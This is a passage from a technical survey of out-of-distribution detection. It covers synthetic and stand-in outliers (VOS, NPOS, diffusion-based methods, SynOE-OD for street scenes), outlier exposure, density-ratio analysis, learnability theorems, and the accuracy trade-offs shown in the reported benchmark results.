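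On 100 ImageNet classes, NPOS missed 5.8% of OOD images on average, compared with 15.1% for a version of VOS with the same classification loss. On all 1,000 classes the miss rates were closer, at 37.9% and 41.3%, and NPOS was worse on two of the four test sets. NPOS depended heavily on its classification loss, which pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster. When Tao and colleagues replaced it with the usual loss, the miss rate on the 100 classes rose to 17.9%. Nearest-neighbour distance had the same miss rate on a network trained without synthetic outliers, so the outliers seem to have helped mainly in combination with tight clusters.

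NPOS can also misplace outliers. Tao and colleagues note that too much noise makes them overlap with ordinary data. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS to train a classifier on new classes over time, reports that some of these outliers can lie among the training samples. They are then labeled as outliers even though they have the features of ordinary inputs.

Outlying features can also come from the backgrounds of ordinary images. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noticed that OOD photographs often share backgrounds with ordinary ones, such as branches behind a bird. They take the regions of each training image where the classifier gives the correct class a very low probability, and train the network to respond weakly to them. This needs no generator, but the background must not belong to a known class. In a tumour scan, the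 regions with a low probability of "tumour" would include healthy tissue, which the brain-scan classifier has to recognise.

### Turning outlying features into pictures

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can turn unlikely features back into pictures. The best-known method is Dream-OOD, which first learns a feature space linked to the text descriptions of the classes. It then samples an unlikely point in that space and uses a diffusion model to decode it into a realistic image. Du's (2025) thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, presents VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD as ways of sampling from low-likelihood regions.

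*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) describes two successors. BOOD moves the features of an ordinary image until they cross the classifier's decision boundary, then decodes the result, so its outliers lie close to known classes. NCIS works in the diffusion model's own embedding space and uses an extra network to learn the shape of each class, which need not be Gaussian.

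The main advantage of these methods over VOS and NPOS is that people can inspect the outliers. If a picture meant to lie outside the class "dog" plainly shows a dog, a reviewer can remove it, but could not have spotted the mistake from the features that produced it.

### Outliers that are too easy or too hard

Synthetic outliers that are too far from the ordinary data are of little use for training the detector, while those that are too near are hard to distinguish from that data. For example, suppose that the scores of ordinary inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of equally many synthetic outliers follow the same curve centred on 10. The best threshold is 5, so the detector will accept a real outlier that scores 4. If the synthetic outliers centre on 1 instead, the threshold moves to 0.5 and the detector flags 31% of ordinary inputs. In this example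 the builder could move the threshold. With many features, the outliers also influence which directions the detector treats as abnormal, and moving the threshold can't correct that.

Du and colleagues compared several kinds of outlier in an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. Their ordinary data was PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rises as the network finds more objects with fewer false detections. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough.

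| Synthetic outliers | AUROC on new classes | Average precision on known classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7% | 48.7 |
| GAN images | 83.7% | 48.5 |
| Blends of ordinary objects | 61.2–64.0% | 44.3–46.9 |
| Ordinary features with added noise | 68.0% | 48.7 |
| Pure noise in place of features | 86.0% | 48.5 |
| VOS | 88.7% | 48.9 |

Only pure noise and VOS did better than using no outliers. Blended objects and noisy features did much worse, probably because they overlap with ordinary data. Pure noise is an easy outlier, but it still gave almost half the improvement that VOS did. A builder who is unsure how difficult the outliers should be may therefore lose less by choosing ones that are too easy than ones that are too hard.

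Karzanov and Detyniecki explicitly set the difficulty of the synthetic outliers in their method, GCOS. They use principal component analysis to find directions in which a class's features hardly vary, and generate outliers at z = μ ± αv, where μ is the class mean, v is one of these directions and α is the distance from the mean. They choose α so that the Mahalanobis distance of z lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances for held-out ordinary examples.

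Such a point's total distance from the mean is only slightly unusual. But that distance comes from a single direction, while an ordinary example's comes from small deviations in many directions. With 128 Gaussian features, the outlier would be about 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean in a direction where ordinary inputs are rarely more than two away.

| Training | Recoloured digits | New dog breeds | Factory defects | Other eye diseases |
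|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% |
| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% |
| GCOS | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% |

Synthetic outliers sometimes made detection worse in these tests, and the method that did so differed between datasets. VOS lowered the AUROC by more than 14 points on factory defects, and Dream-OOD lowered it by 9 points on dog breeds. GCOS had the highest average AUROC, but its lead on dog breeds is weak evidence because that test included only 100 ordinary images. Two of the tests also conflict with the class rule, because they count a familiar digit in a new colour and a scratched bottle as outliers.

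### Medical images and the choice of space

Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that methods developed on everyday photographs can fail on medical images. They also generated synthetic inliers, extra examples that the detector should accept. They tested detectors on ten medical datasets, using both images of a different type or organ, which are mostly far-OOD, and images of conditions absent from training, which are near-OOD. The table gives averages over the ten datasets.

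| Synthetic outliers | Synthetic inliers | AUROC, other image types | AUROC, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Generalized ODIN, a scoring method) | None | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Features (VOS) | None | 67.6% | 58.0% |
| Features (VOS) | Altered images | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Damaged images | None | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| Damaged images | Altered images | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Damaged images | Features | 98.5% | 86.5% |

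Without synthetic inliers, damaged images were far better than VOS features for recognising other types of image, but both were only slightly better than guessing for new classes. Narayanaswamy and colleagues attribute the advantage of damaged images to their greater variety.

Combining damaged images with feature-space inliers gave the best result in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was new classes in one dataset, where VOS with altered images scored half a point higher. The feature-space inliers come from the tails of class Gaussians, the same region where VOS takes its outliers. In these medical datasets, treating the tails as inliers worked better than treating them as outliers, perhaps because patients with the same condition vary more than a Gaussian fitted to the training data would predict.

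The comparison shows that a builder can't assume that unlikely examples of a class are out-of-distribution. For the brain-scan classifier, those examples could be the unusual tumours that doctors most need it to recognise. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the inliers, because the damaged images in the last row may differ from those in the two rows above it.

### Adding unusual objects to street scenes

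*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) presents SynOE-OD, a pipeline for generating, checking and using outliers. It addresses object detectors' tendency to learn to treat anything without a label as background. If a detector draws no box around a sofa on the road, an OOD score for boxes can't flag the sofa.

They first asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene and got 90, including alligators, penguins, bookshelves and tyres. They then used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model guided by text prompts, to add these objects to photographs taken from cars. They did this by inpainting, which regenerates one region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. Some of the objects replaced a known object, such as a car, and others were placed on empty road.

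Inpainting does not always produce the requested object, so Ilyas and colleagues checked each inpainted region with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in text. If they had prompted for a penguin in place of a car, they searched for both.

| What the region shows | What Grounding DINO finds | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A penguin | A penguin | Fit the box to it and label it as an outlier |
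| Another car | A car | Restore the original image and the label "car" |
| No clear object | Nothing | Delete the box |

They reverted 11% of the attempts because the original kind of object had reappeared. For 1,307 of the 9,952 cars they tried to replace, the result was another car. The main training set had 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 outliers. They added a single class for all outliers to an existing object detector and trained it on these images. Earlier evidence for an added class was mixed. Adding one had worked in Vernekar and colleagues' two-dimensional example, but Du and colleagues found that it raised the miss rate of VOS from 48% to 65% on PASCAL VOC.

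Ilyas and colleagues tested three detectors on real photographs from OoDIS, a benchmark of unusual objects in street scenes. The best earlier baseline uses text prompts to find unusual objects and has no special training for the task. The scores are average precision, averaged over increasingly strict standards for how closely the boxes fit the objects.

| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
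|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier baseline | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| SynOE-OD, small DINO-DETR | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| SynOE-OD, large DINO-DETR | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

The best results (57.6, 29.4 and 39.2) come from two different detectors, but the Grounding DINO version alone beat the baseline on all three test sets, by about 7 points on the first two and 16.5 on Fishyscapes. RoadAnomaly may be harder because its images come from the web and can show flocks of sheep, while the training images contain at most three outliers each.

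The synthetic outliers made a large difference. Without them, the small DINO-DETR scored 12.0 on RoadObstacle and 2.4 on RoadAnomaly, even when Ilyas and colleagues counted every box it drew as a possible outlier. In another comparison on RoadObstacle, SynOE-OD found 85% of the unusual objects and VOS only 3%. VOS outliers are features of boxes the detector has already drawn, so they can't teach it to find objects it overlooks. SynOE-OD also drew 471 wrong boxes for 474 correct ones.

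### Where the improvement came from

Twenty of the 90 items also appear in the test sets, so the detector may have memorised the items. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 from the training images and, for comparison, removed 20 others that appear in no test set.

| Items removed | DINO-DETR, RoadObstacle | DINO-DETR, RoadAnomaly | DINO-DETR, LostAndFound | Grounding DINO, RoadAnomaly | Grounding DINO, LostAndFound |
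|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| 20 found in the test sets | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| 20 unrelated | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 25.1 |

Removing the matching items hurt about as much as removing unrelated ones, slightly more with DINO-DETR and slightly less with Grounding DINO. The detector therefore did not need to see an object in training to find it later. This is weaker evidence about truly unfamiliar objects, because the list still contained dozens of animals after the removal, and training on goats and antelopes partly prepares a detector to find sheep.

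Accurate labels mattered more than the choice of items. When Ilyas and colleagues kept the boxes of the replaced objects instead of fitting new ones, average precision on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9 to 1.3. A penguin that replaces a car fills only part of the car's box, so the detector probably learned to draw boxes that were far too large. In another test, they left 2,741 outliers in the images without labels, which trained the detector to treat them as background. The score on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0 to 20.0 with DINO-DETR and from 29.3 to 20.1 with Grounding DINO. Deleting the same objects from the images lowered the score by less than one point.

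Adding the class also lowered average precision on known objects by 2.0 points, from 40.8 to 38.8. The largest losses were for bicycles (3.5 points) and trailers (3.2). Both are rare in the data, and inpainting had replaced about a third of their examples. Buses are rare too, but Ilyas and colleagues replaced none of them, and average precision for buses fell by only 0.7 points. Developers could probably avoid some of this loss by not inpainting over rare objects.

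Using fewer outliers also reduces the loss on known objects. With outliers in a quarter of the selected images, the detector lost only 0.4 points on known objects, but it scored 46.4 on RoadObstacle, compared with 48.7 with the full set.

Longer training also shifted the balance. Over four passes through the data, the score on LostAndFound fell from 36.1 to 27.5, while the score on known objects rose from about 34 to 41. Ilyas and colleagues could see the decline because they had real outliers to test on, and they compared training settings on the same benchmarks. A builder without real outliers would not know when to stop training, so the published scores may be somewhat better than a new user would get.

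### Costs and label errors

Feature-space methods need much less computation than pixel-space methods. Tao and colleagues trained NPOS on 100 ImageNet classes in 30.8 minutes, compared with 30.0 minutes for VOS, another feature-space method. Diffusion methods must generate every outlier as a full image, which Ye and colleagues and Karzanov and Detyniecki consider a significant disadvantage. SynOE-OD generates its images once, before training, so developers can reuse them for several detectors.

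Image generation also requires many small decisions about prompts and settings. Ilyas and colleagues used three crop sizes because the size strongly affected the quality of the inpainting. Grounding DINO takes class names as text input, and changing the added class's name from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised its score on RoadAnomaly by 5.5 points but lowered it on LostAndFound by 1.7. The vocabulary also needs attention, because ChatGPT's list included "monster", several sizes of pylon, and dogs and cats, which are not unusual in a street. A builder has to decide whether the written rule requires flagging dogs and cats.

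Label errors are the most serious problem because they train the detector to reject what it should accept. If Ilyas and colleagues had left the 1,307 regenerated cars in place, about 8% of their outlier labels would have been on cars. Restoring those cars raised average precision on cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

Automatic checking with Grounding DINO can confirm only objects that the model recognises, and the pipeline discards the rest. The strangest outliers are therefore the most likely to be left out of the training set, although the detector may benefit most from them.

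People should therefore check some of the images as well, as Ilyas and colleagues did for part of their dataset. If they check a random sample of 300 outliers and find no wrong labels, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the labels are wrong. The builder should also sample the discarded images, because checking only the accepted ones can't show what the filter removed.

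## What a detector learns from stand-in outliers

After checking the synthetic outliers, the builder trains the detector on them. Web photographs that show none of the known classes can serve the same purpose. Both are stand-in outliers, because they take the place of OOD inputs that the builder cannot sample. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced the most common way of training on them.

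### The outlier exposure objective

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual classification loss, and training minimises the sum:

E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ(x′)]

Here x is an ordinary input with correct class y, x′ is a stand-in outlier, K is the number of classes, and fₖ is the softmax probability of class k. The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K. For the brain-scan classifier, a stand-in adds 0.69 to the second term if the classifier outputs 50% healthy and 50% tumour, but 2.31 if it gives one class 99% and the other 1%.

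The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, values they chose on validation outliers, separate from their test sets, so that classification accuracy barely changed. In most experiments they fine-tuned a trained classifier with the new objective, for ten passes through the images or two through the text. The detector's score is still softmax confidence, which should now be low on anything that resembles the stand-ins.

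Apart from a constant, the second term is the same KL term that Lee and colleagues used with their GAN. The main change is that the outliers come from an existing dataset, so there is no generator to train.

### Ranking by a density ratio

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what this kind of training would produce under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and a network that could fit them perfectly. The simplest case is a detector that only learns to separate ordinary inputs from stand-ins. Let p(x) be the density of ordinary inputs at x, q(x) the density of stand-ins, and π the share of stand-ins in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the ideal output is

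P(stand-in | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(x) shows that this probability depends on x only through the ratio q(x)/p(x), and rises with it. The ideal detector therefore ranks inputs by how much more common they are among the stand-ins than in the ordinary data. Changing π changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The formula does not include the density of the real outliers, so the builder's choice of stand-ins determines which inputs the detector ranks as suspicious.

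Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that two other methods lead to the same ranking. One trains the energy score to be low on ordinary inputs and high on stand-ins. The other adds a class for outliers and uses that class's probability as the score.

Outlier exposure with softmax confidence differs slightly. At any given x, the network is trained towards the correct class when the example is ordinary and towards equal probabilities when it is a stand-in. Its best output is a weighted average of the two, so the largest softmax probability is

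r(x) · [c(x) − 1/K] + 1/K

where r(x) is the probability that x is ordinary and not a stand-in, and c(x) is the probability of the likeliest class if x is ordinary. If the classes never overlap, c(x) is always 1 and only the density ratio matters. If they do overlap, the score mixes the ratio with the difficulty of the classification. For the brain-scan classifier, a clear tumour with a 10% chance of being a stand-in has a confidence of 95%. So does a scan that is certainly ordinary but has only a 95% chance of showing a tumour. When healthy and tumour are equally likely, the confidence is 50% whatever the density ratio, and the detector can't use the ratio at all.

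### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number. Ordinary inputs follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the stand-ins follow N(3,1). The ratio of the stand-in density to the ordinary density is exp(3x − 4.5), which rises with x, so the ideal detector flags large numbers. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags x above 1.645 and catches 91% of the stand-ins.

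If the real outliers follow N(−3,1) instead, the same detector catches about two in a million. It usually gives them a lower chance of being outliers than it gives ordinary inputs. With equal numbers of ordinary inputs and stand-ins in training, that chance is about 1% for an input at 0 and about one in 730,000 for an input at −3. The AUROC on these outliers is 1.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. More stand-ins from N(3,1) would not help, because the detector already has the correct ratio for that distribution.

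The table repeats the calculation for other stand-ins. The outliers near 0 follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, as readings might from a faulty sensor that always reports something close to the average. Every detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and mixtures contain equal shares of each group.

| Stand-ins | Detector flags | Caught at 3 | Caught at −3 | Caught near 0 |
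|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 3 | x above 1.645 | 91% | almost none | none |
| At 3 and −3 | x beyond 1.96 on either side | 85% | 85% | none |
| Near 0 | x within 0.063 of 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 47% |
| All three groups | x beyond 2.25 or within 0.032 of 0 | 77% | 77% | 25% |

Every region the detector flags adds to its false-alarm rate, which is limited to 5%, so flagging more in one region means flagging less in another. The stand-ins determine which regions it flags. Adding stand-ins at −3 raises detection there from almost nothing to 85%, but lowers detection at 3 from 91% to 85%. Outliers near 0 are hard to catch even with perfect stand-ins, because many ordinary inputs lie there too.

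A detector trained on brain scans with masses pasted in might learn to look for extra tissue, and so rate the shrunken brains of Alzheimer's patients as less anomalous than healthy ones. Labelled anomalies from real use can bias a detector in the same way if they cover only some kinds of outlier.

### Why noise is not a neutral choice

A builder might try to avoid the choice by spreading the stand-ins evenly over all possible inputs. Their density q(x) is then constant, so the detector flags inputs where ordinary data are rare. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that training against uniform noise is therefore equivalent to estimating the density of the ordinary data and flagging low values. In the one-dimensional example, this approach works well for outliers on either side.

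However, ranking inputs by the true density of the ordinary data is not the best ranking for any particular outliers. Li and colleagues consider ordinary inputs from N(0,1) and outliers from N(2,1). Ranking by the true ordinary density gives an AUROC of about 86%, while ranking by x itself gives 92%. If the density model is a normal curve with an adjustable mean, moving the mean far to the left makes the model fit the ordinary data worse but detect these outliers better, because its ranking gets closer to ranking by x.

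The problem is more serious with images, because density reflects many details that are irrelevant to what should be flagged. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that captures how common each breed is would typically rate any dog as 100 times more suspicious than any cat, although both are ordinary.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that a density model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to house numbers from SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street photographs, than to CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC for detecting the house numbers as outliers was 15.8%. Training the model to give web photographs lower densities than CIFAR-10 images raised the AUROC to 75.8%, although the web photographs were not pictures of digits.

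### Real and generated outliers

The web photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues also used them to test whether a GAN could supply equally good outliers. Using Lee and colleagues' code, they trained one classifier alone and another together with a GAN. They then trained the second classifier further on the real photographs. The false-alarm rates below are for thresholds that catch 95% of OOD inputs.

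| Stand-ins | False-alarm rate, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | False-alarm rate, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| GAN images | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| GAN images, then real photographs | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

The GAN images slightly raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 but also increased false alarms at the chosen threshold. Real photographs clearly improved both. They also worked without a GAN, reducing false alarms on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 9.5% in a separate experiment. Lee and colleagues had reported better results with GAN images, but they tuned a new network for each kind of test outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues used one network for all of them, which is closer to real use, where a builder doesn't know which outliers the detector will encounter.

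These results are for GANs from 2018, and later generators make much better images. In a newer comparison, real photographs still worked better than features drawn from the tails of each class, as in VOS. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and a 5% false-alarm rate, the miss rate was 33.6% for VOS and 4.7% for outlier exposure with real photographs. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.8% and 43.1%. Neither comparison includes outliers from diffusion models.

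Real photographs have drawbacks too. Someone must remove images of the known classes, and a large web collection can contain other unwanted material. The dataset 80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn by its creators after other researchers found offensive pictures in it.

### Variety, size and easy cues

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried making outliers by adding noise to ordinary images. The classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. This follows from the density-ratio argument, because the noise alone is enough to separate these outliers from ordinary images, so training does not push the network to learn any other differences.

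The variety of the stand-ins seemed to matter more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as stand-ins had an average AUPR of 78.5%. AUPR summarises the share of flagged inputs that are really OOD across all thresholds. The average rose to 85.1% with 30 classes, but only to 85.3% with 50. This experiment doesn't fully separate variety from number, because each extra class also adds images.

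Another pair of results suggests more convincingly that the variety of stand-in outliers matters more than their number. Using all of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, as stand-ins for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped, but 50,000 images from the much more varied web collection worked almost as well as a larger sample from it.

Stand-ins can also be varied but too easy to recognise. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers, and detection improved significantly after they processed the sentences to look more like the ordinary text. Without this step, the network could rely on superficial cues to the source. When they gave more weight to the most difficult images, detection improved on the hardest outliers but became slightly worse on pure noise, so a mixture of easy and difficult stand-ins is safer than only difficult ones.

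### Outliers unlike the stand-ins

The density-ratio argument applies to ideal detectors, and a real one may do better or worse on new kinds of input. If an input is unlike both the ordinary data and the stand-in outliers, both densities are close to zero, and their ratio is a poor guide to how a trained network will respond. That depends on which features the network learned. If it learned in detail what the ordinary classes look like, it may reject many things it has never seen.

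Some of the evidence for this is encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on house numbers with web photographs as stand-ins, then tested it on emojis. The false-alarm rate, again with 95% of outliers caught, fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as stand-ins. These are their miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate:

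| Test outliers | No stand-ins | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% |
| Smooth noise | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| Classrooms | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% |
| Tiny web images | 53.4% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% |

The faces and classrooms are weak evidence of generalisation, since OpenImages contains plenty of people and rooms. The smooth noise is better evidence because it doesn't look like a photograph. But outlier exposure barely helped on CIFAR-100, whose small pictures of objects and animals are the most similar to CIFAR-10. The average fell from 53% to 15%, so a builder who looked only at that figure would miss how little the method helped on CIFAR-100.

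With 80 Million Tiny Images as stand-ins, the miss rate on CIFAR-100 fell much further, from 62.9% to 26.1%. Both CIFAR datasets come from that collection, so the stand-ins resembled the test outliers in source and style as well as subject. A builder can't count on such a close match in deployment.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a detector by outlier exposure, using house numbers as the only stand-in outliers. The detector missed 0.03% of other house numbers. On seven other kinds of outlier it missed 64% on average, about as many as a classifier trained without stand-ins.

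A detector that relied only on separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers did worse still. Its AUROC was 37% on classrooms and 39% on uniform noise, so it usually ranked these outliers as more ordinary than CIFAR-10 images, much as the one-dimensional detector did with outliers at −3. Combining it with the classifier's confidence reduced the average miss rate from 73% to 46%. This is the main practical argument for a mixed score, although the pure ratio would be better if the stand-ins matched the real outliers. For builders who don't know which outliers to expect, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend multiplying the probability that an input is ordinary by the probability of its most likely class.

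Li and colleagues showed the same weakness in a network with an added "other" class. They trained the network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". They then tested it on the remaining classes and used a language model to measure how similar each class's name was to the names of the training classes. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but it did not recognise hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

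The experiment used only two classes of stand-ins, far fewer than anyone would use in practice, so it shows how the method fails more than how often it does. Detectors trained with SynOE-OD's much longer list of objects could also find objects that were not on the list. In Li and colleagues' larger test, outliers from several hundred classes improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that look very different from photographs.

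### The cost in accuracy

In the same test, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure made the classifier worse at recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, then tested both on images with covariate shift. Two test sets contained photos of the same classes from other collections, and a third contained CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, including fog, blur and noise. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these sets by more than 10%, averaged over three training runs.

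The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images also fell significantly. This conflicts with two earlier results. Bitterwolf and colleagues' classifier was 95.2% accurate without stand-ins and 95.1% with them, and Hendrycks and colleagues reported a negligible change. The projects used different networks, stand-ins and training settings, and nobody has isolated the cause of the difference. The two earlier results concern unaltered images, so they don't contradict the larger loss under covariate shift.

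Training on stand-ins would not reduce an ideal network's accuracy. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula, it shrinks the gaps between the class probabilities but keeps their order, so the most likely class stays the same. A real network makes small errors, which matter more when the gaps are small. If outlier exposure changes the prediction for a car in fog from 90% "car" and 10% "truck" to 52% and 48%, a slight error is enough to reverse the answer. This is a plausible explanation for the lost accuracy, though Li and colleagues did not test it.

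Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged inputs. A less accurate classifier does little harm if a radiologist reads every scan from a new scanner anyway. But if the builder wants the classifier to keep working on those scans, outlier exposure could prevent that. Similarly, the builder of a car that has to drive in fog should measure accuracy on foggy images before and after adding stand-in outliers to the training data.

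One possible remedy is to give the detector its own output. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network with an output for each known class and one more to separate ordinary inputs from stand-ins. The two parts share most of the network, but training never pushes the class outputs toward uncertainty. This version missed 16.0% of outliers on average, compared with 15.2% for outlier exposure, and was 95.3% accurate on ordinary images. It might also avoid the loss under covariate shift, but we can't tell from those figures.

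### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a training method can work on any outliers using only ordinary training examples. They call detection learnable for a family of distributions if, as the training set grows, a single method approaches the best performance its models can achieve, whichever distributions in the family are the real ones.

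Out-of-distribution detection is provably not learnable for the family of all distributions, except with trivial models. The difficulty comes from overlap between ordinary data and outliers. Suppose some healthy scans look exactly like scans of an unknown disease. The best detector accepts those scans if the disease is rare and flags them if it is common. Ordinary training scans contain no information about the disease's base rate, so no method can make the right choice in both cases. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but detection is still not learnable under that measure, because different outliers can require opposite rankings of the same two inputs.

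Fang and colleagues showed that even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the models have limited capacity, meaning they can't label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Such models are usually enough to learn ordinary classification. But a finite training set always leaves gaps between examples, and in detection an outlier could lie in any of them.

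For fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, they proved that some network is large enough to learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result helps little in practice because there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of CIFAR-10's size, and no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

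Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether the definition of learnability was too strict. It requires a fixed number of training examples to be enough for every distribution in the family. They also considered a weaker definition, which lets the number depend on the distribution and lets the method keep collecting examples until it has enough. Even under this definition, and with no limit on the models, detection is not learnable if the only assumption is that ordinary inputs and outliers don't overlap.

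### What theory leaves possible

Detection becomes learnable under this weaker requirement if every outlier is at least a known distance τ from every possible ordinary input. Garov and Chaudhuri's rule is to accept an input only if no outlier distribution consistent with the training examples could have produced it. When τ is known, the detector accepts anything within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It never misses an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the ordinary region.

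If the ordinary region also has a limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough. That number can be enormous, because the number of examples needed to fill a region grows exponentially with its dimension. Garov and Chaudhuri proved similar results for ordinary or OOD densities that change smoothly, again assuming no overlap.

Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable with suitable models, and that flagging inputs far from their nearest training examples works when a gap separates OOD inputs from ordinary ones and the input space is bounded. They warn that near-OOD detection may not be learnable, since near-OOD inputs can overlap with ordinary ones. For example, there may be no gap between an Alzheimer's scan and a very similar scan of a healthy older patient.

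These theorems concern guarantees over whole families of distributions. They imply that a detector guaranteed to work must rest on some assumption about where outliers can lie, and ordinary data alone can't confirm that assumption. A particular detector may still work on particular outliers. Both papers also leave stand-ins out of training. Fang and colleagues say they did so because real OOD data may not be available.

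### A guarantee that depends on the stand-ins

Wang and colleagues analysed training with stand-ins directly. They proved that, with high probability, the trained network satisfies

risk on real data ≤ best possible training risk + α · L · W + sampling error

The risk on the left is the classification loss on ordinary inputs plus α times the loss on real outliers. The outlier loss is low when the network is uncertain about those inputs. The best possible training risk is the lowest value of the same sum with stand-ins in place of real outliers. W is the Wasserstein distance between the stand-ins and the real outliers, which is the average distance one set would have to move to turn into the other. L limits how quickly the loss can change with the input. Adding ordinary examples and stand-ins shrinks the sampling error but not W, so more stand-ins of the same kind can't make up for their difference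 from real outliers.

The proof assumes a bounded loss and a finite L. W depends on the real outliers, so the builder can't calculate it before deployment.

The result is an upper limit on the risk, so a large W weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that detection will fail. In the one-dimensional example with stand-ins at 3, outliers from N(6,1) and outliers clustered near 0 are both about 3 away from the stand-ins. The detector catches more than 99.99% of the outliers from N(6,1) and none of those near 0. Detection here depends on whether the outliers lie beyond the stand-ins or on the side of the ordinary data, which distance alone doesn't capture.

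Wang and colleagues used their result to design a method called DAL. It trains on the most harmful distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the stand-ins, rather than on the stand-ins alone. In practice, DAL shifts the features of each stand-in towards values that make the classifier more confident, then trains the classifier to be uncertain on the shifted features. The distance in the guarantee falls from W to W − ρ, or to zero if ρ is larger than W. But the best possible training risk can rise, because the network has to handle a wider range of outliers.

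The one-dimensional example shows that this drawback can be severe. Stand-ins at 3 are a distance of 6 from outliers at −3, so ρ would have to be 6 to cover those outliers fully. But the ordinary distribution is only 3 from the stand-ins, so the method would be training the detector to flag ordinary inputs long before it reached the outliers at −3. Stand-ins on the left would work better, if the builder knew to include them.

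Smaller shifts did help in Wang and colleagues' experiments. DAL reduced the average miss rate from 43.1% to 29.7% with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, and from 4.7% to 2.7% with CIFAR-10. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on CIFAR-100 images, the difficult near-OOD case, the miss rate fell from 29.4% to 25.5%. Training could fail when they combined a very large ρ with large steps in the search for harmful features. They chose ρ using held-out ordinary images and held-out stand-ins. A builder could do the same, but this test can't show how far away the real outliers are.

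## Testing a detector without deployment data

After training a detector on synthetic outliers, a builder wants to know what share of real outliers it will miss. Without real outliers, the easiest test is to hold out some synthetic ones before training and count how many the detector catches. Because these come from the same generator as the training outliers, a good result shows only that the detector can detect that generator's output. For example, the one-dimensional detector from the density-ratio argument catches 91% of held-out synthetic outliers at 3 but almost no outliers at −3.

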